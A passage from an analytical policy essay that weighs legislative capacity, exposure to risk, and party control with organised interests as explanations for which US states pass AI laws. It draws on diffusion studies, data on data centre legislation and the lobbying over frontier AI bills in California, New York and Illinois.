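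Other research complicates the link between resources and copying. The political scientist Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources were *more* likely to introduce the American Legislative Exchange Council's model bills, according to a London School of Economics blog post. Both findings could be right, because introducing a model bill is different from passing one unchanged.

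If complex subjects need more capacity, strong and weak legislatures should differ most on those subjects. *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) tested this with 18 policies. Well-resourced legislatures again rewrote more text on average, but poorly resourced ones rewrote complex policies at about the same rate as well-resourced ones. Perhaps a complicated law is harder to copy without adapting it. Whatever the reason, the evidence that poorly resourced legislatures copy more is weakest for complex subjects such as AI.

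### AI bills and the Squire ranking

Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, used keyword software to count the AI-related bills in 43 states during the 2023 and 2024 regular sessions, then compared each state's count with its Squire rank, a measure of legislative professionalism.

The states at the extremes fit the capacity view. California, New York and Massachusetts have three of the four most professional legislatures in the comparison, and all three had many AI bills. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho, which rank 42nd, 36th and 29th of the 43 legislatures, had one each.

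Several states higher on the list of AI bills do not fit the pattern. Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism but fifth for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th and seventh. New Jersey ranked sixth for professionalism but only 13th for AI bills. Virginia's legislature, despite its modest Squire score, later passed HB 2094, the broad AI bill that the governor vetoed. Utah is 46th in Squire's own ranking of all fifty states, but by the end of 2025 it had taken almost as many major actions on AI as New York.

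The comparison has two weaknesses even where the pattern holds. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions can handle more bills on every subject, so a high count of AI bills may mostly reflect that capacity rather than a particular interest in AI. Langehennig calls the count "somewhat blunt" as a measure of innovation. A better test would use the share of each state's bills that concern AI, or count only the bills that passed.

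The other weakness is that capacity overlaps with party control. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, Republicans controlled two, and control of the other two was divided. Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Langehennig's ranking cannot show whether North Dakota had one AI bill because its legislature is small and part-time or because its Republican majority did not want to regulate the technology.

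### Committees as borrowed expertise

Legislatures can also draw on outside expertise. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched every state for AI committees, including task forces and advisory councils that governors had set up, and found them in 31. Eighteen had published a report. States often create such committees because policymakers lack technical knowledge and resources, which supports the idea that AI strains ordinary legislative capacity.

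Expert committees also weaken the prediction that AI laws will come from the legislatures with the most capacity. If a part-time legislature can appoint a dozen experts for a year, its Squire score will understate what it can do. Even in California, which has the highest score in the country, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around a report by outside experts whom Governor Newsom had convened.

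Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research by Parinandi and others, which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but the states that set them up may already have meant to legislate.

The content of the committees' reports gives less reason to expect them to lead to frontier laws. Migineishvili and colleagues coded the 18 reports for the benefits and risks they discussed, and compared the risks with a published catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports emphasised benefits over risks. Their discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific, and the risks they covered overlapped only partly with those in the catalogue. A state could therefore get much advice about using AI in schools and hospitals but very little about catastrophic risk.

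The people on these bodies also face limits. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. Those interviewed before publication described making decisions with whatever knowledge, capacity and time they had. The council had added to the state's expertise, but its members, like legislators, were short of these resources.

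### Evidence that capacity does not predict adoption

The main objection to the capacity view comes from a much larger set of laws. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from guns and abortion to taxes and wills. If researching and drafting a new policy takes the same amount of work in any state, large and rich states should manage it more easily and act first more often.

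DellaVigna and Kim counted how often each of the 48 contiguous states was among the first to adopt a policy, and found that neither population nor income per person predicted the count, before 1990 or after. California was among the first most often, but Texas and Florida ranked in the middle, and Connecticut, a much smaller state, ranked near the top. The share of people living in cities was the only demographic trait that predicted early adoption in both periods. From 1990 to 2020, the average state was a first adopter 0.58 times a year, and a state one standard deviation more urban than average was a first adopter about 0.15 more times a year.

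Population and income did not reliably predict which states followed, either. DellaVigna and Kim estimated how much a state's chance of adopting a policy depended on whether similar states already had it, using several measures of similarity on a common scale. In the 2010s, the largest coefficient was 0.64, for states whose governments were fully controlled by the same party, compared with 0.42 for nearby states and 0.20 for states with similar populations and economies. Before 2000, party control did not consistently predict adoption.

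Other studies point in a similar direction but don't settle the matter. Mallinson's *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* describes a meta-analysis of 507 statistical models from 185 articles published between 1990 and 2018. The pooled results supported a positive effect of adoption by neighbouring states and of liberal government. Republican control, divided government and ideological distance from earlier adopters made adoption less likely. Mallinson does not list legislative professionalism among the supported effects, although the abstract of the full article, *Growth and gaps* (2021), names it among the variables examined. Mallinson also notes that researchers often leave professionalism out of their models, so the pooled evidence on it comes from fewer than 507 models.

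For regulation in particular, the meta-analysis found that liberal citizens made adoption more likely, while Republican control and divided government made it less likely. Most AI laws that bind companies would count as regulation.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as capacity. DellaVigna and Kim's main analysis uses population and income, which are loose proxies for a legislature's staff and time. Texas has a large population and economy, but its legislature has a middling Squire score. DellaVigna and Kim include a measure of legislative professionalism for 1973 to 2014 in an appendix, but they base their conclusion about capacity on population and income.

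DellaVigna and Kim took most of their policies from an existing database of more than 700, 187 of which came from the Uniform Law Commission, a body that writes model statutes for all the states to use. A legislature needs little drafting capacity to pass a law that lawyers elsewhere have already written. Capacity could be unimportant for that kind of law but important for the first law on a new technology, and an average over several hundred policies would hide the difference.

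An average can also hide an effect that depends on circumstances. Neither DellaVigna and Kim nor Shipan and Volden found a general tendency for better-equipped states to pass more laws. Shipan and Volden detected an influence of professionalism on smoking laws only because they examined how legislatures responded to local rules.

DellaVigna and Kim's data show whether and in which year a state adopted a policy, but do not include the text. A state that spent two years writing an original law and a state that copied it in a week would both count as adopters. Jansa and colleagues did measure copying, but their model uses legislative professionalism to explain only copying, not adoption, so their results cannot show that professional legislatures pass more laws.

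The simple version of the capacity view, in which professional legislatures pass more laws on difficult subjects, still lacks consistent support. Jansa and colleagues describe the earlier research on professionalism and innovation as "surprisingly mixed", with some studies finding a positive relationship and others finding none or a negative one.

### Capacity and the quality of laws

Defenders of the capacity view can fall back on the more modest claim that politics may decide whether a state passes a law, while capacity affects how original the law is and how well it suits the state. This would reconcile most of the evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a later study by Jansa and a co-author found that copied laws achieved less than laws that states had adapted to their circumstances. But Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news outlet for state and local officials, that "adopting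 a copied policy is better than not adopting any policy."

The history of the frontier laws gives this position some support. The most professional state legislature produced the original text, and Illinois legislators had time to examine outside audits and add them.

It is harder to show that capacity made any of these laws better. Cosine similarity measures how much a law's wording differs from that of earlier laws, and a badly drafted law can also differ a lot. Nobody can yet compare the frontier laws by their results, since New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027.

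The modest version also implies that a shortage of staff should no longer be much of an obstacle, since legislatures can copy California's text. Yet none of the forty legislatures that rank below Illinois has a frontier law. Most have had only one regular session to pass one, but if drafting capacity had been their main obstacle, one or two might have copied the text by now.

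## The view that AI laws follow exposure to risk

Even a legislature that can copy laws from elsewhere needs a reason to take up a subject. People who explain AI laws by exposure to risk expect that reason to be a local problem. Voters complain about harms they have suffered or seen, newspapers report them, and officials who do nothing may lose their seats. A legislature should therefore be more likely to act, and to pass a strong law, where the problem is worse. Political scientists call this predictor "problem severity."

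The exposure view explains well which subjects AI laws cover. Laws on deepfakes far outnumber laws on frontier models. Fake nude images and chatbots that encourage self-harm have hurt identifiable people, whose families can testify at a hearing. No state has yet suffered a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so a legislator who puts deepfakes first is responding to the complaints constituents bring.

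It is harder to explain why one state passes an AI law and another doesn't, because deepfakes and chatbots do harm in all fifty states. A proper test of this view needs a problem that is much worse in some states than in others.

### Hazardous waste

Contaminated land is a good test of this view because the sites don't move and officials can count them. Daley and Garand (2005), in *Horizontal diffusion, vertical diffusion, and internal pressure in state environmental policymaking, 1989-1998*, studied state programmes for abandoned and uncontrolled waste sites. Some states had written rules about as strict as Superfund, the clean-up programme that Congress created in 1980, while others had taken different approaches.

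Daley and Garand wanted to explain how strong each state's programme was, rather than whether or when the state adopted one. Their model included the severity of the state's own waste problem, its politics, pressure from interest groups, and its wealth and population. It also included diffusion from other states in the region and from the federal government.

States with more severe waste problems had stronger programmes, as the exposure view predicts. But richer states also had stronger programmes, and the influence of other states in the region was particularly large. The effect of wealth could equally support the capacity view, since a rich state can afford more inspectors and lawyers. The regional effect is harder to interpret because neighbouring states often have similar industries, so some of what looks like influence between them could be a shared problem that the severity measure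 missed.

A second study shows that the kind of exposure matters as well as the amount. *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, examines why some states adopted strict liability for hazardous waste, which makes polluters pay for a clean-up even if they were not careless. States with more large manufacturing plants were more likely to adopt it, but those with more large mines were less likely. The study suggests that states may have thought strict liability better suited to industrial sites than to pollution from mines. The political influence of mining companies could also explain this pattern. Residents' education, the state government's resources and political variables also helped to predict whether a state adopted strict liability.

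The severity of environmental problems predicts environmental policy, but it is only one of several influences, and having more of a polluting industry does not always make a state more likely to adopt the stricter rule.

### Data centres

Data centres, buildings full of computers that can train and run models, are the AI industry's closest equivalent to waste sites. Large ones use huge amounts of electricity and often a lot of water, and neighbours can hear the cooling equipment. If exposure to risk drives any AI-related lawmaking, it should drive laws on data centres.

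According to Brennen, states did little about data centres for about fifteen years except give them tax breaks. That changed quickly. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that about 32 per cent of the 308 bills in an earlier collection created or increased incentives for data centres, compared with 11 per cent of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures. By the end of July 2026, those legislatures had adopted 47 measures, of which sixteen impose new regulations on data centres and nine cut back incentives.

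The timing fits the exposure view, because the burden from data centres was growing. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) cites the Electric Power Research Institute, a power-industry research body, which estimates that data centres used 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and expects them to use 9 to 17 per cent in 2030.

The content of the laws also fits this view. Debtwire's *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026), from a financial news service, counts 30 data centre laws in 16 states between the start of the year and 14 June. Ten mainly protect households from higher electricity bills. Debtwire's *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026) gives the details. Idaho, much of which is high desert, restricted the water that future data centres may use for cooling. Tennessee made owners pay the full cost of the infrastructure their data centres need.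 Arizona put a three-year pause on applications for data centre tax relief.

Virginia is the best example. Data centres already use about a quarter of its electricity, and their share could reach 39 to 57 per cent by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. The state passed nine of the 30 laws. One tells the utility regulator to ensure that households do not subsidise customers drawing 25 megawatts or more. Another requires developers of very large sites to study the noise at homes and schools within 500 feet before a local government approves the site.

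Yet Virginia was not the first state to pass a major law. When Harvard's Belfer Center surveyed the subject, Texas had already passed SB 6, a wide-ranging 2025 reform, while disagreement among legislators and interest groups had prevented meaningful change in Virginia. Virginia had the worst problem, but its industry also had the most to lose, which may have delayed reform.

### Whether the most exposed states acted

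Virginia alone cannot show whether exposed states were generally more likely to pass data centre laws. Of the 46 states that held a regular session in 2026, 16 (35 per cent) had passed at least one such law by mid-June.

The result depends on how one measures exposure. The simplest measure is the number of data centres. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) lists the fifteen states with the most, including planned ones. The share of a state's electricity that data centres use is probably a better measure, because a hundred data centres put more strain on Oregon's grid than on California's. Wilson ranks the states by this share, and fourteen are above the national figure. The American Public Power Association names seven states besides Virginia where data centres could use more than 20 per cent of electricity by 2030.

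| Measure of exposure | Most exposed states that passed a law | Other states that passed a law |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen states with the most data centres | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Above the national share of electricity | 6 of 11 (55%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Could pass 20% of electricity by 2030, including Virginia | 5 of 7 (71%) | 11 of 39 (28%) |

*States without a regular session in 2026 are left out.*

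The number of data centres predicts hardly anything. A random draw of 16 of the 46 states would include at least six of the fourteen about one time in three. The forecast of electricity use does much better, and a random draw would match it only about 4 per cent of the time. But that result rests on seven states and is the best of three measures, so it deserves less confidence than the 4 per cent suggests.

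The table probably understates how much the exposed states did. In mid-June the legislatures were still in session in California, Ohio, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, which are all among the fifteen states with the most data centres. Some governors had also acted without their legislatures. Illinois's governor announced a two-year pause in data centre tax incentives, citing the legislature's inaction. Ohio's governor told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new exemptions until legislators had studied them. Pennsylvania's governor set conditions for state support and warned that the existing tax exemption could cost $517 million a year by 2030–31.

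By 14 June, nine of the fifteen states with the most data centres had acted, counting both laws and governors' actions, compared with twelve of the other 35. New York followed a month later. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Hochul decided to act on her own. *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026) describes her executive order as the first statewide moratorium in the country. Legislation to curb data centres was still awaiting her signature in September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

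### States that acted without many data centres

The moratorium bills fit the exposure view poorly. Legislators in at least 14 states proposed one in 2026. Only the legislatures of New York, Maine and Vermont passed one, and the governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed theirs. Maine and Vermont are among the ten states where data centres use the smallest share of electricity on Wilson's chart. Virginia, where the share is by far the largest, passed nine laws on managing data centres but no moratorium.

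One explanation is that a state with few data centres gives up few existing jobs and little tax revenue by imposing a moratorium. An industry's presence gives a state reasons both for and against regulating it. Maine's governor, for example, supported a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one local project.

Legislators may also be reacting to problems they expect. Pew found that 67 per cent of planned data centres are in rural areas, compared with 13 per cent of operating ones, and that 39 per cent of planned ones are in counties that have none. Idaho's water law applies to future data centres, and Maine's law on tax breaks covers only those that start operating from August 2026. If expected harm counts as exposure, both states fit the view better. But the view then becomes harder to disprove, because almost any state can expect some data centres. Louisiana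 also needs explaining, because Meta is building the country's largest campus under construction there, yet the state is not among Debtwire's 16.

Harm can also cross state lines. Maryland is not among the fifteen states with the most data centres, but it shares a regional grid, PJM, with Virginia. The Belfer Center reports that PJM's congestion costs, which arise when power lines cannot carry the cheapest electricity to where people need it, rose by 64 per cent in 2024. MultiState (2026) reports that Maryland and South Carolina passed laws in 2025 on the rates that large electricity users negotiate with utilities. In 2026 Maryland changed its rules again to limit what households pay for such users. Counting only the data centres inside Maryland would leave out much of the problem its legislators were trying to solve.

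The weakest part of the exposure view may be its account of voters. Pew surveyed 8,512 American adults in January 2026 and compared those living within five miles of an operating or planned data centre with everyone else. The two groups had similar opinions about how data centres affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. If exposure led to laws mainly by changing the minds of people nearby, the two groups' opinions should have differed.

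This evidence counts against the view less than it seems to. Distance from a data centre is a poor measure of exposure to higher bills, because customers of the same utility can pay for the same new power lines whether they live two miles away or two hundred. A few angry residents can also influence a council or a legislator without changing the average opinion in a survey. Brennen reports that dozens of cities have paused data centre development, which suggests that many of the people most affected complained to local government first.

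The data centre laws moderately support the exposure view. States where data centres use a lot of electricity, or soon will, were more likely to act, but in ten of the 16 states that passed laws, data centres used a smaller share of electricity than they did nationally.

These laws are the best evidence for the exposure view, but they also have little to do with the dangers of AI models. Bernard found that state bills treat data centres as physical installations and almost never mention objections to AI itself, although such objections motivate some of the activists. A law that makes a data centre pay for its power lines, for example, would read the same if the data centre were not used for AI.

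### What exposure to catastrophic risk could mean

A legislator who wants to know whether a state has a hazardous waste problem can look at a list of sites. Nobody can make such a list for catastrophic AI risk. There have been no mass-casualty events to count by state, and a model trained in one place can help someone in a second place attack a third. Saying that frontier laws follow exposure therefore means little until one says which connection to the risk matters. There are at least five possibilities:

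- **Where companies build models.** The executives and engineers who decide how to test a model and when to release it mostly work in a few cities.
- **Where the computers are.** Companies train and run models in data centres, which are often far from their headquarters. A thief might try to steal a model's weights there, and an official who wanted to shut a model down might have to go there.
- **Where people use AI.** Heavy use could expose a state to models that malfunction in its businesses and public services.
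- **Where an attack or failure would do most damage.** This depends on what there is to damage, such as banks, refineries, ports and power grids.
- **Where people would be harmed.** If everyone faces the same risk, a state's exposure simply rises with its population.

The table compares eight states on the measures that are easiest to obtain. The developers it covers are seven large American companies that build AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which makes Grok. The data centre counts are Pew's, for February 2026. The comparison with the national share of electricity comes from Wilson, and the populations are Census Bureau estimates for 2024.

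| State | Headquarters of the seven developers | Data centres operating | Data centres planned | Share of electricity compared with US | Population, millions | Frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 277 | 54 | Below | 39 | Yes |
| Texas | SpaceX | 296 | 170 | Above | 31 | No |
| New York | None | 148 | 6 | Below | 20 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | None | 78 | 51 | Below | 13 | No |
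| Illinois | None | 139 | 123 | Above | 13 | Yes |
| Virginia | None | 398 | 287 | Above | 9 | No |
| Washington | Microsoft, Amazon | 124 | 11 | Above | 8 | No |
| Massachusetts | None | At most 92, including planned | | Below | 7 | No |

If exposure means being where companies build models, California is by far the most exposed state, and it was the first to pass a frontier law. But Washington and Texas, the next most exposed, have no such law. New York and Illinois have frontier laws, though none of the seven headquarters is in either state. AI companies have offices in New York and Chicago, but they also have offices in many cities in states without a frontier law.

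If exposure means having the computers, Virginia appears to be the most exposed state, because it has the most data centres, yet it has no frontier law. Counts of data centres are only a rough guide, though, because they include small sites that have nothing to do with AI. They also vary with the method used. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), which tracks data centres using permits and satellite images, lists 1,419 in operation, while Pew lists more than 3,000. Cleanview counts only whole buildings, while some directories count several rooms in one building as separate data centres. The state rankings differ too. Pennsylvania is eleventh on Pew's list but third on Cleanview's, behind Virginia and Texas, when planned buildings are included.

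The largest campuses matter more for frontier models, since training one takes an enormous number of chips. In November 2026 the largest operating campus in the country was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Shelby County, Tennessee, with 1,836 megawatts of capacity. The next two were in Indiana and Virginia. The largest under construction were in Louisiana and Texas, each planned at more than 6,000 megawatts. None of the ten largest operating campuses or the ten largest under construction was in California, New York or Illinois. Cleanview does not separate AI data centres from others, and one of the ten operating campuses is a bitcoin mine, but the pattern is still close to the opposite of what we would expect if AI laws followed exposure to risk.

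Figures from Anthropic give a rough idea of where people use AI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, took each place's share of the conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and divided it by the place's share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population.

A score of 1 means that people in a place use Claude about as much as expected for its population. The District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, both higher than California. Utah's heavy use might help explain why it has been so active on AI despite having a small part-time legislature, which is one of the puzzles for the capacity view. But Utah has no frontier law. The index also covers only one company's chatbot, in 2025, and many people in a state using a chatbot for homework doesn't necessarily mean that a model runs anything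 important there.

A state's exposure to an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A cyberattack meant to cause financial chaos might target banks in New York, one meant to cut off fuel might target refineries in Texas, and one meant to disrupt the internet might target data centres in Virginia. Legislators in each state could reasonably call it the most exposed and argue for a frontier law on that basis, but of the three, only New York has one.

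Some of the worst dangers would hardly depend on where an attack took place. If someone used a model to help make a contagious biological weapon and released it in Ohio, people in all fifty states might be ill within weeks, and a resident of Idaho would face roughly the same risk as a resident of California. Every state legislature would then have an equally good reason to act, so problem severity could not explain why some states pass AI laws and others don't, unless severity is measured by the total number of people at risk in each state.

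### Population and the case of Illinois

Total population fits the three frontier laws well. California, New York and Illinois are all among the six most populous states. If three states were picked at random, the chance that all of them would be in the top six is about one in a thousand, which is lower than the chance that all of them would be among the ten states with the most professional legislatures. But both calculations use a cut-off that just includes Illinois, and neither accounts for the copying between the states.

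The fit is also weak evidence that AI laws follow exposure in particular, because legislative professionalism and many other things also rise with population. Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, the other three states in the top six, all have more people than Illinois.

Illinois is therefore the hardest of the three to explain by exposure to risk. Its population is within half a million of Pennsylvania's, and neither state has the headquarters of a major developer. Illinois has more data centres than Pennsylvania, and they use a larger share of its electricity, but the same is true of Virginia, which has not passed a frontier law. Any catastrophe that made people in Illinois feel especially threatened would threaten Pennsylvanians about as much. The politicians who promoted the Illinois law gave reasons that would apply just as well in Pennsylvania.

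States have acted on widely shared dangers before. California cannot noticeably cool its own summers by cutting its emissions, but it became a leader among the states that passed climate laws after President George W. Bush decided in 2001 not to submit the Kyoto Protocol, the international treaty on emissions, for ratification. Many states became more active on climate once it was clear that the federal government would not. But exposure to a danger that everyone shares does not explain why one legislature acted and others waited.

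### Knowledge and leverage from hosting developers

Defenders of the exposure view can reply that the industry's location in California matters even if Californians are in no special danger. The state's legislators represent districts where many AI researchers live. They can talk to people who train models, academics who study them and people who have resigned from the companies, often without leaving the state. When Governor Newsom wanted expert advice on frontier models in 2024, he could find much of it in California.

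Hosting the companies also gives California power to change what they do. The state's labour law protects the employees most likely to notice that something is wrong. A company can threaten to leave, but moving thousands of engineers is expensive, and some would probably join a competitor instead.

This is a plausible explanation of why California acted first, but knowledge and leverage are different from exposure to harm. Suppose OpenAI moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Denver. Californians would be in no less danger from its models, and Coloradans in hardly any more. But California's legislature would lose some of its contacts and some of its power over the company. If that loss would have made SB 53 less likely, then the cause was what legislators knew and could do, not how much risk their constituents faced. The knowledge part of the argument is closer to the capacity view,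 because it concerns expertise of a kind that the Squire index leaves out.

Washington State is the best test of whether hosting AI developers is enough to produce a frontier law. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there, and data centres use an unusually large share of the state's electricity. In the spring of 2026, the legislature passed two laws on data centres, one tying large data centres to the state's clean-energy deadlines and the other removing some of their tax exemptions. If hosting AI companies made legislators worry about catastrophic risk, Washington should have been among the first states to pass a frontier law, but it has not passed one.

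Companies can also use their local importance to resist regulation. A legislator whose district depends on an employer has a strong reason to listen when the employer says a bill would drive it away. Strict liability for hazardous waste was less common in states with many large mines, and something similar could happen with AI. California shows both effects, since its legislature passed SB 1047 and its governor vetoed it. Anyone who expects hosting AI companies to encourage laws in some cases and prevent them in others needs to say in advance which effect will be stronger, and so far nobody has a good way to do that.

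A state can have leverage over a developer without hosting it. New York's law applies to companies that deploy a frontier model in the state, wherever they built it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in California, took part in private talks over the Illinois bill. A developer can fairly easily keep its engineers out of Illinois, but it would not want to give up nearly 13 million potential customers there.

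Such leverage grows with the size of a state's market, which may be part of the reason that all three frontier laws come from populous states. It cannot be the whole reason, because Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania have more people than Illinois but no such law. In May 2026 Florida barred utilities from passing data centre costs on to households and small businesses, and confirmed that local governments may refuse to let the centres be built, but it has placed no comparable duties on the companies that develop AI models.

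## The view that AI laws follow party control and organised interests

Party control explains the pattern of frontier laws better than population does. Of the six most populous states, only the three where Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers of the legislature have frontier laws. Republicans had the same control in Texas and Florida, and the parties shared power in Pennsylvania.

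People who explain AI laws by politics argue that a law passes when a majority is willing to regulate and an organised campaign supports the law. They think the other two views mistake the cause, because large Democratic states also tend to have well-staffed legislatures and many technology companies. Capacity and exposure would therefore seem to predict frontier laws even if they had no effect. Politics also explains some cases that the other views have difficulty explaining. Ohio has one of the most professional legislatures in the country, but Republicans control it. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, but until January 2026 it had a Republican governor, who vetoed the broad AI bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

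Party control alone does not explain which states have frontier AI laws. Sixteen states had Democratic trifectas in 2026, and thirteen of them, including Washington and Massachusetts, have no such law. Anyone who holds this view has to show that organised campaigns explain why only the other three do.

### How AI bills became partisan

State legislators of both parties once held similar views on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Forty-five per cent would have supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. The parties did not differ significantly on when to start or on risk assessments, and were only six points apart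 on the social and ethical risks.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Support for giving government more capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, who also thought it much more important to listen to private companies.

Only about 2 per cent of the invited legislators took part, none of them from California or Texas. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few lobbyists had yet tried to change the legislators' opinions.

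Jacobson and colleagues also traced four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican legislator proposed a bill on the software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct, so supporters dropped the requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the software. The Republican-controlled legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

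In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but the state's 2022 limits on facial recognition won some Republican support.

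A bill's promoters can influence what kind of debate it gets. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill, for example, covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming one about crime.

On this theory, frontier bills should be fairly easy for Republicans to accept, because they ask companies to publish plans and report accidents, and they address a new danger that the parties have not long argued about. Illinois's SB 315 partly supports this. The law firm Akerman describes the bill as bipartisan, and no House Republican voted against it. But a majority also decides which bills reach a vote, and no Republican majority has brought a frontier bill to one. The Trump administration's opposition to state frontier laws gives Republican leaders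 a reason not to. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so their work provides little evidence about whether parties stop these bills.

### Chatbot laws under both parties

The chatbot laws of 2026 are the clearest evidence against explaining AI laws by party control alone. Of the fourteen states that passed one in the first half of the year, six had Democratic trifectas and eight had Republican ones. Brennen also found that 69 per cent of states with Democratic trifectas and 61 per cent of those with Republican ones had passed some AI law. The table gives those shares as numbers of states and adds the frontier laws.

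| Party control in 2026 | States | Any AI law, January to June | Companion chatbot law, January to June | Frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | 16 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Republican trifecta | 23 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Divided | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Even the small gap between the parties in the third column is misleading, because the column includes Texas, Montana and North Dakota, the Republican states that held no regular session in 2026. Republicans passed an AI law in 14 of the other 20 Republican states, or 70 per cent.

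Divided states passed fewer laws than trifecta states of either party. Full control by one party may matter more than which party holds it, since a bill then doesn't need agreement between rivals. Some divided states, such as Pennsylvania and North Carolina, still had months left in their sessions in July, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Party affected what the chatbot laws contained. Republican-supported bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight, but they were not always easier on companies. According to Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Oregon, a Democratic state, let individuals sue.

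Republicans will evidently regulate AI companies to protect children. Their voters already care about this, and Trump's executive order of December 2025 listed it among the areas that states should remain free to regulate. Party control therefore predicts little about AI laws in general. It may still predict frontier laws, but there are only three of them, so the evidence is thin. Three states picked at random would all be Democratic trifectas about 3 per cent of the time.

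### Model bills

Organised interests can influence a law most directly by writing it. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers work at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation.

They compared the bills with three model bills from outside groups. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, reportedly developed one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote another, the Online Civil Rights Act. The third came from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council.

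The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. They then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions were needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences matched it at 80 per cent or more.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
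| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4 per cent) closely resemble any of the three models, so these three groups did not write most of the bills.

The few matches follow party lines. Five of the twelve bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee text were in Congress, and the other seven were in Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Washington. The conservative model appeared in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, which all have Republican legislatures. Workday's text appeared mostly in Democratic states, where a company selling hiring software had most reason to fear a strict law, but Oklahoma also had a similar bill.

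A match does not prove who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee did not release its text until December 2023, yet four bills introduced that year resemble it. Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so sponsors may have added the similar provisions after the text came out. Alternatively, the committee may have borrowed from existing bills.

The study covers introduced bills, so it does not show whether bills based on a model are more likely to pass. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and campaigning against Workday's text may partly explain its decline in 2025. The ACLU is a participant in these arguments as well as an observer, because it endorsed a federal bill that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee model.

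Text matching also misses influence that doesn't come through a template. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting and amending Idaho's bill on pretrial software. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software makes such releases easier. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an established industry threatened by AI can be an effective advocate for regulating it and can win Republican support.

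### Who backed and fought the frontier bills

The frontier laws had organised supporters from the start, including the Secure AI Project in both California and Illinois. The companies that the laws regulate changed sides as the text changed.

OpenAI opposed earlier frontier bills, according to Engine. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability, according to Munis. A developer that met the bill's conditions would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, even if the model had helped someone create a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill. A month later OpenAI endorsed the compromise, SB 315, as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", in a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

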